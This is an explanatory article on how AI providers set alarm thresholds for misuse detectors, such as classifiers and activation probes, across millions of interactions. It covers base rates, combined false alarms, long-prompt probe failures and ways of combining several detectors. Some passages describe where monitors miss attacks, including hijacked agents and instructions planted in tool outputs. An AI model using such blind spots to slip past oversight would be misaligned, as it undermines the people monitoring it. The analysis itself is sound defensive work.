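# Setting Alarm Thresholds When Many Safety Detectors Screen Millions of AI Interactions

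## What must a threshold achieve when harmful interactions are rare?

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that offer large language models to the public screen interactions for signs of serious misuse, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Most of this screening is automatic. A detector is a program that reads an interaction (one user request and the model's reply), or the model's internal state during it, and scores how harmful it looks. The company sets a threshold, and the detector flags every interaction whose score reaches it. Most of what people send is harmless, and the threshold determines both how many innocent users the system interrupts and how many dangerous requests it lets through.

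Some detectors are text classifiers, language models that a developer has trained further on labelled examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained theirs at Anthropic on examples that another model wrote to fit a list of permitted and forbidden topics. A developer can also skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the text. This is more flexible, but a second model as capable as the first can double the compute needed for a reply. An activation probe avoids most of this extra compute. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and a probe is a small statistical model, often a logistic regression, that takes those numbers as input. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, only the probe itself adds compute, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár,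 Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains. Google now runs such probes in Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

A flag can cut off the reply in mid-sentence, as it does with Sharma and colleagues' output classifier. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, a flag from the classifiers sends the request to a less capable Claude model. Other flags call up a slower, more accurate detector, save a record for later study, or send the case to a person; OpenAI (2025) describes pairing real-time classifiers with human review. One score can also drive several responses. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, describes clearing ordinary emails automatically, sending doubtful ones to an analyst and worse ones to a specialist, and blocking only the most extreme without a human decision. A false alarm does very little harm if it adds a line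 to a log, and more if it blocks a chemistry student's homework question, so the same detector may need a different threshold for each response.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

At a given threshold, a detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless interactions it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful interactions it flags. Together they are the detector's operating point. The miss rate is one minus recall. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and recall, or leaves them unchanged, so fewer false alarms usually mean more misses.

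A reviewer who opens a flagged interaction wants to know something else: how likely is it that this one is really harmful? That is precision, the share of flagged interactions that are harmful, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all interactions that are harmful. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the harmful traffic that the detector flags, and the denominator adds the harmless traffic that it flags by mistake. When π is tiny, the mistaken flags can far outnumber the correct ones.

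Suppose a provider handles 10 million interactions a day and 100 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.001%. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 90 of the harmful interactions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged interactions would be harmful.

| False-positive rate | True flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
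|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If each flag took a reviewer two minutes, the top row would need more than forty people working full-time to find 90 cases. Better recall would barely improve precision, which would rise from 0.9% to 1.0% if the detector caught all 100 harmful interactions at the same false-positive rate. Only a lower false-positive rate makes a real difference, and it has to fall to roughly the prevalence before half of the flags are genuine. The table also understates the difficulty, because it holds recall at 90% throughout, and a real detector would normally lose some recall as its false-positive rate was lowered.

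Psychologists call the failure to take this into account the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical actions by an AI system before they happen, corrects for it by reporting precision at a stated prevalence of 8%. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it catches at least 75% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. At 8% prevalence, a monitor that catches exactly 75% can reach that precision with a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. In the 10-million-interaction example, the same standard would require a rate of about 0.0003%, nearly nine thousand times lower. The 8% is itself a proxy, taken from the rate of malicious user requests.

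Measured detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to catch AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that an attacker has taken over. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. At 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%, or about 250 false alerts per true one. Precision also depended on the harmless cases, because several detectors flagged those chosen to resemble attacks more often than ordinary ones. A false-positive rate therefore depends on the traffic as well as the detector. A cybersecurity firm and a recipe site could run the same detector at the same threshold and get very different numbers of false alarms.

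### Ranking, probability and operating point

Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful interaction scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the area under it averages recall over false-positive rates from zero to 100%. A provider that can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% will only ever use the leftmost thousandth of that curve. A detector could have zero recall in that range and full recall at every higher false-positive rate, and its AUROC would still be 0.999.

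A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many of the cases it should catch at its alarm threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that had to predict whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant for 10%, gave false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao treats the result as under-supported because the experiment fell short of the minimum of 40 harmful cases set beforehand. On a separate task, spotting high-stakes requests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 had a recall of only 64% at its 5% threshold. A 5% threshold is also very loose for public traffic, because it would mean half a million false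 flags on 10 million interactions a day.

Probability calibration means that, for example, about 80% of interactions scored 0.8 are harmful. It is useful, but it holds only for the mix of traffic on which someone checked it. If a detector is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that the interaction is harmful. If the detector then screens traffic where one interaction in 100,000 is harmful, and harmful and harmless interactions each look just as they did in the test, those odds fall by a factor of about 100,000, as the prior odds did. An interaction scored 0.8 then has about a 0.004% chance of being harmful.

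Even when scores are calibrated for the right traffic, a provider has to measure how the harmless scores are distributed to know how many harmless interactions lie above a given cutoff. Bista and colleagues aimed for a 1% false-positive rate on emails by adjusting scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which they had prompted to estimate the probability of phishing. The model returned only eleven distinct values. Two standard calibration methods, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, can change such scores, but they cannot reverse the order of two emails or separate emails that share a score. The cutoff therefore fell in the same gap between values whichever method the team used, and the false-positive rate was 4.0% each time. At 50,000 emails a day, almost all of them legitimate, that is roughly 2,000 false alarms a day instead of the planned 500.

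So a provider that wants a given false-positive rate has to choose its threshold specifically to achieve that rate. A high AUROC means that a good threshold may exist, and good probability calibration helps the provider compare cases, but neither determines where to set the threshold.

### What the production figures measure

Anthropic has published rates from real traffic. Sharma and colleagues ran classifiers for chemical-weapons content over 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, and the model with classifiers refused 0.38 percentage points more of them than the same model without classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, in which a probe screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. This system flagged 0.05% of live requests over the month to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that scored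 requests without acting on them. On 10 million interactions a day, the two rates would produce 38,000 and 5,000 flags.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, based on two rates that were measured differently. The earlier rate, 0.38%, is the increase in refused conversations over an unguarded model, while the new rate, 0.05%, is the share of all queries that the system refused. The earlier rate also rests on about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so chance alone could shift it by some 40% in either direction. In the paper's own comparison, a last-generation system refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new one refuses about a third less. The new system has a clearer advantage in misses. Testers whom Anthropic paid to break the safeguards found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the last-generation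 system.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the generation of the technology. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the team had prioritized robustness over everything else. For the classifiers behind the 0.38%, they searched for the pair of thresholds, one for requests and one for replies, that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits on public test data. A refusal rate set on public data does not carry over exactly to production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Both rates were below the target, but the procedure did not guarantee that they would be.

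None of these production figures is strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the figure in the paper covers all refused queries, some of which were presumably harmful. A flag rate equals πr + (1 − π)f, true flags plus false ones. When harm is much rarer than false alarms, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate. In the worked example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces a flag rate of 0.1009%. The approximation gets worse as detectors improve. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the same traffic gives a flag rate of 0.0019%, almost twice as high. For practical purposes, 0.05% is an upper bound on the system's false-positive rate. How far the true rate falls below it depends on the prevalence of harm, which someone would have to estimate separately.

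Using the flag rate to estimate how much harm is occurring is a much bigger mistake. It is a tempting one because companies do use their monitoring to measure prevalence, and OpenAI lists this among the uses of its own. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates this error for language models that label content. When violations are rare, the relative error is roughly f/π, and recall makes little difference. That ratio is 100 in the worked example, so the raw flag rate would overstate the amount of harm about a hundredfold.

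### What the threshold-setter has to decide

The figures above use three units. Sharma and colleagues count conversations, Cunningham and colleagues count queries, and Anthropic said of Fable 5 at launch that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions. A session can hold many requests, and each is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector flags 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 2% of harmless sessions with twenty requests. In Gao's example, a 5% rate per opportunity becomes 40% for a task with ten opportunities if errors are independent, and can be anywhere between 5% and 50% if they are not. The threshold-setter should therefore choose the unit that matches the consequence, which is the request if a flag blocks one reply and the whole task if a flag stops an agent's work.

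A provider must also choose which error to limit. It can limit the share of harmless interactions that it flags, the chance of even one false alarm, the share of false alarms among its flags, or the harmful interactions that it misses. A threshold that satisfies one limit may badly violate another. Anthropic prioritized limiting misses when it launched Fable 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that many were innocent, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. To set any of these limits, a provider must also decide what counts as harmless. Experts who checked the mistaken labels in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted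 Sampling* mostly found borderline rather than plainly innocent content.

Setting a limit also requires choosing whether it applies to each detector separately or to all of them together, and to all traffic or to particular kinds of user. An average can hide large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry-related queries, so a chemist may meet far more refusals than you would expect from the overall 0.38%.

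The last choice is how long the limit must hold. Someone who sends twenty harmless requests a day to a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has about a 45% chance of at least one false flag within thirty days, if the errors are independent. The rate may also change during that time. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) finds that routine updates to the underlying model can shift the false-positive rate at an unchanged threshold while barely changing the AUROC, so a provider that monitors only the AUROC will miss most of these failures.

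## What happens to false alarms when any one detector can raise the alarm?

A provider that runs several detectors on the same interaction has to turn their scores into one decision. The simplest method is max-aggregation, which compares the highest score with a single cutoff. *AERIC* (2026), a study of monitors for harmful dialogue, scores one of its comparison systems, Google's ShieldGemma-9B, this way. For each exchange, ShieldGemma-9B produces a probability under each of four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information), and the highest becomes its score.

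This looks like one test, but it is really several. The highest of a set of numbers reaches a cutoff exactly when at least one of the numbers does. For scores s₁ to s_K and a cutoff c,

max(s₁, …, s_K) ≥ c exactly when s₁ ≥ c or s₂ ≥ c or … or s_K ≥ c

Max-aggregation is therefore the same as letting any detector raise the alarm, with the same threshold c for every detector. Each detector has its own false-positive rate at c, and a single detector can flag a harmless interaction that all the others pass.

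### The combined false-positive rate

Write f_i for the false-positive rate of detector i and F for the rate of the whole set. A harmless interaction escapes a flag only if every detector passes it. If the detectors err independently, the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, so

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_K)

Ten detectors at 1% each give 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

Independence is a strong assumption, but F has limits that hold without it:

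largest f_i ≤ F ≤ f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K

The lower limit holds because the set flags everything flagged by the detector with the most false alarms. The upper limit holds because adding up the detectors' separate false alarms counts every wrongly flagged interaction at least once, and counts it twice if two detectors flag it. For ten detectors at 1% each, F is 1% if all ten flag exactly the same harmless interactions and 10% if no two ever flag the same one. On 10 million interactions a day, almost all of them harmless, that range is about 100,000 to 1 million false flags. If the detectors' errors are independent, F is close to the upper limit because two rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

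In tests of real detectors, the combined false-alarm rate is also close to the sum of the individual rates. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four text classifiers, two activation probes and Latent Guard, a method that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each detector to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts, or 100 prompts. When either detector in a pair could raise the alarm, the 21 pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of the prompts, with a median of 1.8%. The two detectors in a pair therefore shared roughly 10 to 50 false alarms, whereas independent detectors would share about one. Their errors were strongly related, but for most pairs the overlap reduced the total only slightly. The three detectors that read the same model's activations overlapped more than most,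 and each pair of them flagged 1.6%. A provider that knows only the individual rates should plan for a combined rate near their sum.

When any one detector can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot monitor with two risk scores, one for what the camera shows now and one for the predicted result of the robot's next actions. Each score has its own threshold, calibrated separately on successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. If each score has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 10%. At the loosest setting tested, 25% each, the upper limit is 50%. A Bonferroni correction keeps the combined rate within a chosen limit by dividing that limit among the detectors.

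### When the scores are on different scales

Detectors that share one cutoff rarely have equal false-positive rates, because their scores are on different scales. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5. Detector A almost never scores anything above 0.2, and it reaches 0.5 on one harmless interaction in 100,000. Detector B reaches 0.5 on 5% of harmless interactions. The combined false-positive rate is then between 5% and 5.001%. Out of 10 million harmless interactions, B flags 500,000 and A flags 100.

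A may still be the better detector, but taking the maximum of the two scores discards nearly everything it measures. Suppose A gives a score of at least 0.15 to 80% of harmful interactions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. An interaction that A scores at 0.19 then deserves attention, but the provider doesn't flag it if B scores it at 0.3. The provider does flag an interaction that A scores at 0.01 and B at 0.51, even though B often gives such scores to harmless interactions.

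Moving the shared cutoff cannot fix this. At 0.15, A would work well, but B might flag 30% of harmless traffic. At 0.9, B would raise fewer false alarms, but A would never flag anything. Taking the maximum only makes sense if scores are comparable across detectors, and nothing in a detector's training makes them comparable. For example, cubing all of B's scores would not change how B ranks interactions, or its AUROC. But a score of 0.5 would become 0.125, so most of B's false alarms might disappear at the same cutoff.

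Published detectors differ at least as much as A and B. In Karne's set, Latent Guard's score is a difference between two similarity measures, not a probability, so a cutoff of 0.5 has no natural meaning for it. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict, bunch so tightly near 1 that its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lies within a hundred-millionth of 1. A cutoff of 0.99 would look strict but still flag at least 1% of harmless prompts. At the correct threshold, numerical noise decided some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict between runs, so Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs.

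*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a detector that reasons before its verdict with one that gives only a label. The reasoning detector put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, while the label-only detector's scores were spread out and well calibrated. If both feed into one maximum, every harmless interaction that the reasoning detector scores 1 is flagged at any cutoff, which sets a minimum for F. A provider could set a separate threshold for the reasoning detector but would gain little, because at a 1% false-positive rate that detector kept only about a tenth of its recall.

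Accurate detectors do not necessarily produce comparable scores either. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error. The study also counts errors made with more than 90% confidence. These are the most harmful errors under max-aggregation, which keeps only the highest score, so a mistaken 0.95 becomes the combined score even when every other detector correctly gives a low one.

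ShieldGemma's four policy scores are probably easier to compare, since one model produces them all in the same format. A common scale makes it possible to control each detector's share of F, but each harmless exchange still has four chances of raising a false alarm, and the detectors' shares add to the total.

### Longer interactions get more chances

A single detector can create the same problem. Many detectors score every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at one step. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) uses the maximum of these scores as the score for the whole reply. Any one token can then raise the alarm, so the formula for F applies with the number of tokens in place of K.

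If each harmless token has a 0.001% chance of reaching the cutoff and the errors are independent, a 1,000-token reply has a 1% chance of a false flag and a 100,000-token document has a 63% chance. Real scores at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, so the rate climbs more slowly in practice. But it cannot fall as text is added, because new tokens never lower the maximum score. The same is true of a maximum taken over the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent's task.

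When a detector checks a reply repeatedly while the model is still writing it, any one check can raise the alarm. *SentGuard* (2026) rechecks the reply after each sentence and counts a safe reply as a false positive if any check flags it. As the paper points out, this is stricter than judging the finished reply once. A provider that tests its detector on finished replies but runs it sentence by sentence will underestimate its false alarms.

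*TRACE* (2026) sorted safe replies into five equal groups by length and measured the false positives of two streaming detectors on each group. On S-Eval, one of its test collections, most of both detectors' false positives came from the longest fifth. An overall rate can hide this. If a detector flags 1% of safe replies and all of those are in the longest fifth, its false positive rate is 5% for people who ask for long replies and zero for everyone else.

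Some detectors require more than one high score unless a single score is very high. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a reply if one token reaches 0.975 or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The two-token condition comes from an earlier detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, and HaloGuard adds the single-token condition to catch very short harmful replies. Requiring two in a row prevents isolated spikes below 0.975 from triggering a flag. If one harmless token in a thousand reached 0.70 independently of its neighbours, both tokens in a given pair would reach it about once in a million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Either condition can trigger a flag at any position, so the false-positive rate still rises with the length of the reply.

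### What happened to Gemini's probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured the length effect on extremely long prompts. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks and chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, using a weighted sum of errors. Then they tested the probes at those thresholds on 33,132 short harmless prompts and 812 long ones, which combined ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

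| How the probe combines its token scores | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, trained with attention weights | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over moving averages | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Maximum over ten-token means | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
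| Mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |

The first two probes have several "heads", each of which scores every token differently. Each probe adds up its heads' highest token scores. This differs slightly from the any-detector rule, but each head's highest score can only grow as the prompt gets longer. Both probes look usable on short prompts, but the 20-head probe flagged about 667 of the 812 harmless long prompts.

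A rough calculation shows why such numbers are unsurprising. If a probe flags 1% of harmless 10,000-token stretches and its errors are independent, it will flag about 60% of harmless prompts that contain 90 such stretches, simply because they are longer.

Averaging token scores over the whole prompt causes missed attacks instead of false alarms. Random variation in the scores cancels out over a long text, so the mean-pooled probe raised even fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. But a harmful request barely affects an average over 900,000 tokens, and the probe missed 99% of the long attacks. A standard attention probe, which gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, had no false positives on the long prompts but still missed 88% of the attacks.

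The probe that takes a maximum over ten-token means avoids both failures. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest average. An isolated high score is usually averaged with nine lower ones, while a harmful passage of ten or more tokens can fill a window regardless of the prompt's length.

Suppose, for illustration, that harmless token scores vary independently around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 3. About one token in 740 reaches the cutoff by chance, so a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens contains about 1,200 such tokens, and a plain maximum is certain to flag it. A simple mean of ten scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32. This puts the cutoff more than nine standard deviations from zero, so a harmless window will almost never reach it by chance. A harmful passage whose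 tokens average 4 passes the cutoff under both rules. The actual reduction in false alarms is smaller, since neighbouring scores are related and the probe weights the tokens in a window unequally.

A little smoothing is not enough to keep false positives low. In the moving-average probe, each new token's score makes up half of the running average, which reduces independent noise only as much as a plain mean of three tokens would. This is the same kind of linear probe as the mean-pooled one, trained in the same way, but it combines the scores differently. That change alone raised false positives from 0.5% to 13.55%, though it also caught almost all of the long attacks, which the mean-pooled probe had mostly missed.

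Another probe that Kramár and colleagues trained with ten-token windows and then ran with a plain maximum flagged only 1.85% of the long harmless prompts, so taking a maximum does not always produce a false positive rate as high as 82%. Results for the max-based probes also varied widely with the random numbers used to start training. The 1.23% rate comes from ten prompts out of 812, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.3%. Another remedy is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained that way had 1.17% false positives and missed 1.34% of the long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train.

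### Twelve thresholds that passed their own test

Raising every threshold until the detectors produce no false alarms on harmless test data can fail badly when there is too little data. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, studied alarms that should go off when further training damages a language model. In a simulation with 12 independent channels, each a monitored statistic, Wang set the thresholds so that no channel gave a false alarm on two healthy calibration series. On new healthy data, the false-alarm rates of the individual channels ranged from 4% to 58%, and 98.5% of the new series set off at least one alarm.

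Calibration produced no false alarms only because Wang set each channel's threshold at the higher peak of two healthy series. A third healthy series from the same source is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest peak of the three, so it exceeds the threshold one time in three on average. With 12 independent channels, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (2/3)¹², or 99.2%, very close to what Wang observed.

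If a detector's threshold sits just above its highest score on n harmless interactions, a new harmless interaction will score above it with an average probability of at most 1/(n + 1). For K detectors, the average combined false-alarm rate is then at most K/(n + 1), regardless of how their scores depend on one another. With twelve detectors, this method needs a reference set of 1,199 harmless interactions to keep that rate at or below 1%, and 11,999 to keep it at or below 0.1%.

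Wang met the same problem in real training runs, where any of five statistics could raise an alarm by rising or falling, which made ten tests. Using the upper limit on F to keep the chance of any false alarm under 5% would mean holding each test to 0.5%. Two calibration runs are too few to confirm a rate that low, because the observed rate can only be zero, a half or one. Wang set thresholds on two of three healthy runs, checked them on the third, and repeated this until each run had been held out once. All three held-out runs raised a false alarm, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations out. Those standard deviations measured variation within a run, and the healthy runs differed from one another by more than that. A provider could make the same mistake by setting thresholds on a million harmless interactions from only two customers.

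### Buying detection with false alarms

The any-detector rule can also inflate the recall of a set of detectors. Adding a detector never lowers recall, because the set still flags everything it flagged before. Part of any increase may come from harmful interactions that were flagged for reasons unrelated to the harm.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit that separates the two sources. They consider one detector that checks each of K steps in an agent's task, but the argument also covers K different detectors reading one interaction. It measures the evidence available to check i by d_i, the total variation distance between the check's observations in harmful and harmless cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of observations in the two kinds of case. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution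 in both and 1 if the check could in principle separate them perfectly.

"Check i raises a flag" describes one such set of observations. Its probability in harmful cases can therefore exceed its probability in harmless cases by at most d_i, which means that the recall of check i is at most f_i + d_i. The recall of the whole set is at most the sum of the separate recalls, for the same reason that F is at most the sum of the f_i. Putting the two steps together,

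combined recall ≤ (f₁ + … + f_K) + (d₁ + … + d_K)

The first sum is the false-alarm budget and the second is the evidence. If the evidence is close to zero, the only way to raise the limit is to allow more false alarms.

False alarms accumulate when any one detector can raise the alarm. If ten detectors each flag 10% of interactions at random, independently of one another, together they flag 65% of harmful interactions and 65% of harmless ones. Recall alone might make this system look useful, even though it can't tell the two apart. Hu and Wang note that K independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1/K, will flag about 63% of harmless cases when K is large.

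The bound is an upper limit on performance, so a set of detectors may do much worse. It also applies only when each check makes its own decision and any single flag raises the alarm. A monitor that reads all the steps together may have evidence that no single step contains.

Adding a detector can allow more false alarms without catching more attacks. Leong (2026) gives a small example in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, which took 49 attack prompts that a main classifier had scored as safe and checked whether backup classifiers disagreed with it strongly enough to raise an alarm. Each alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean inputs, which allows about 5% false alarms. The best single backup caught 46 of the 49 attacks, the best two together caught 48, and all three also caught 48. By the limits on F, the false-alarm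 rate could be as high as 10% with two backups and 15% with three, so the third allowed more false alarms and caught nothing new. Even the two extra catches from the second backup may not show a benefit, because the single backup might have made them too if Leong had loosened its threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the pair. A fair comparison has to hold F fixed by tightening the individual thresholds whenever a detector is added.

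## Does adding detectors reduce the number of misses?

Adding a detector usually catches more harmful interactions but also raises more false alarms. Lowering the threshold of an existing detector might catch just as many for the same number of extra false alarms. A fair test therefore compares recall with and without the new detector at the same total false-positive rate.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 60% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and adding a second detector raises recall to 66% and the combined false-positive rate to 2%. If the first detector alone would reach 68% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, then adjusting its threshold would give two points more recall than adding the second detector.

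### How much the misses overlap

The usual argument for several detectors multiplies their miss rates. If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful interactions and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for any two detectors that read the same input. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses,

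joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful interactions, the share that both miss is 1% when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. A positive correlation makes the second detector less useful, but adding it still reduces misses as long as it catches anything the first one misses.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often detectors missed the same actions, using 560 actions by AI agents that a safety system should have blocked. Two language models prompted to judge the actions each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also tested a layer of 174 fixed text patterns, which missed 13.4% on its own. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both this layer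 and one of the judges, almost exactly what independence predicts. Pairing that judge with the text patterns therefore left fewer misses than pairing it with the other judge, even though the patterns missed more on their own.

Improving one detector may not reduce the number of cases that the whole set misses. Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a human as misses). But any three of the four judges, working together, would already have caught all the extra cases.

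Misses can overlap even if two detectors have nothing in common, because some harmful inputs are harder to recognize than others. If half of all harmful interactions are so obvious that no detector misses them, and two detectors independently miss 20% of the other half, each detector misses 10% overall. Both miss 2%, twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences in difficulty explained much of the overlap among the seven safeguards they tested. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap among the judges these differences explained, because estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how difficulty and misses were defined.

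Neither the formula nor Yang's experiment fairly tests whether to add a detector, because both take each detector's threshold as given. Under a fixed false-alarm budget, adding a detector would require stricter thresholds.

### The best rule for a fixed false-positive rate

Several detectors give each interaction a list of scores. The likelihood ratio of a list is how common it is among harmful interactions divided by how common it is among harmless ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the rule with the highest recall among all rules that keep the false-positive rate at or below a given limit. That rule flags every interaction whose likelihood ratio is above some cutoff. The lemma in this form assumes that scores vary continuously. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) credits the result to a 1933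 paper by Neyman and Pearson.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule, with cutoff k, to any rival with the same false-positive rate. The rules differ on two groups of score lists, those that only the ratio rule flags and those that only the rival flags. Because the false-positive rates are equal, harmless interactions fall into these two groups equally often. Every list in the first group is at least k times as common among harmful interactions as among harmless ones, while every list in the second is less than k times as common. The first group therefore contains at least as much of the harmful traffic, so the rival cannot have higher recall.

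Adding a detector can never lower the best achievable recall at a given false-positive rate, because an uninformative score doesn't change the likelihood ratio. If recall does fall at that rate after a provider adds a detector, the problem is how the provider combines the scores.

The lemma also explains why people add detectors' scores. If two detectors' scores are independent among harmful interactions and also among harmless ones, the joint likelihood ratio is the product of the two detectors' ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Many classifiers report a logit, the logarithm of the odds that an input is harmful. For a well-calibrated detector, the logit equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus a constant. If two such detectors are independent in this sense, the sum of their logits ranks interactions in the same order as the joint ratio.

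A provider usually can't compute the joint ratio because it has plenty of scores from harmless interactions but few from harmful ones, and future harmful interactions may look different. It therefore has to combine the detectors' scores with a simple rule, such as taking the maximum or a weighted sum, and each rule works best against a different kind of harm.

### Two detectors and a 1% budget

Suppose two detectors produce independent scores. On harmless interactions, each score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On harmful interactions that a detector responds to, the mean is 2 instead. The total false-positive rate must be 1%.

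A single detector needs a threshold of 2.33 and catches 37% of the harmful interactions it responds to. Under the any-detector rule, each detector may flag only about 0.5% of harmless interactions, so both thresholds rise to 2.57 and each detector's recall falls to 28%. If both respond to the harm, at least one catches it 49% of the time. A third rule, flagging when the two scores add up to at least 3.29, catches 69% of the same interactions. The summed scores average 4 for harmful interactions, while for harmless ones their standard deviation is only 1.41 because independent noise partly cancels.

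| Rule, at a total false-positive rate of 1% | Recall if both detectors respond | Recall if only one responds |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 37% | 37% if it is the right one, 1% if not |
| Either detector passes its threshold | 49% | 29% |
| Sum of the two scores | 69% | 18% |

The right-hand column covers harm that only one detector can recognize, as when one is trained on cyberattacks and the other on biological weapons. The other detector then adds noise to the sum but no information, and recall drops to 18%. Recall drops less under the any-detector rule, to 29%, because the other detector uses up only half of the false-alarm budget.

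Both results follow from the lemma. For these bell curves, the likelihood ratio of a single score x is e^(2x − 2). If both detectors respond, the joint ratio is e^(2(x₁ + x₂) − 4), which depends only on the sum of the scores. If exactly one responds and either is equally likely, the joint ratio is the average of e^(2x₁ − 2) and e^(2x₂ − 2). Because exponentials grow quickly, the larger score nearly always largely determines this average, so the best rule is very close to taking the maximum. If the provider knows which detector will respond, the best rule is to ignore the other one, which brings recall back to 37%.

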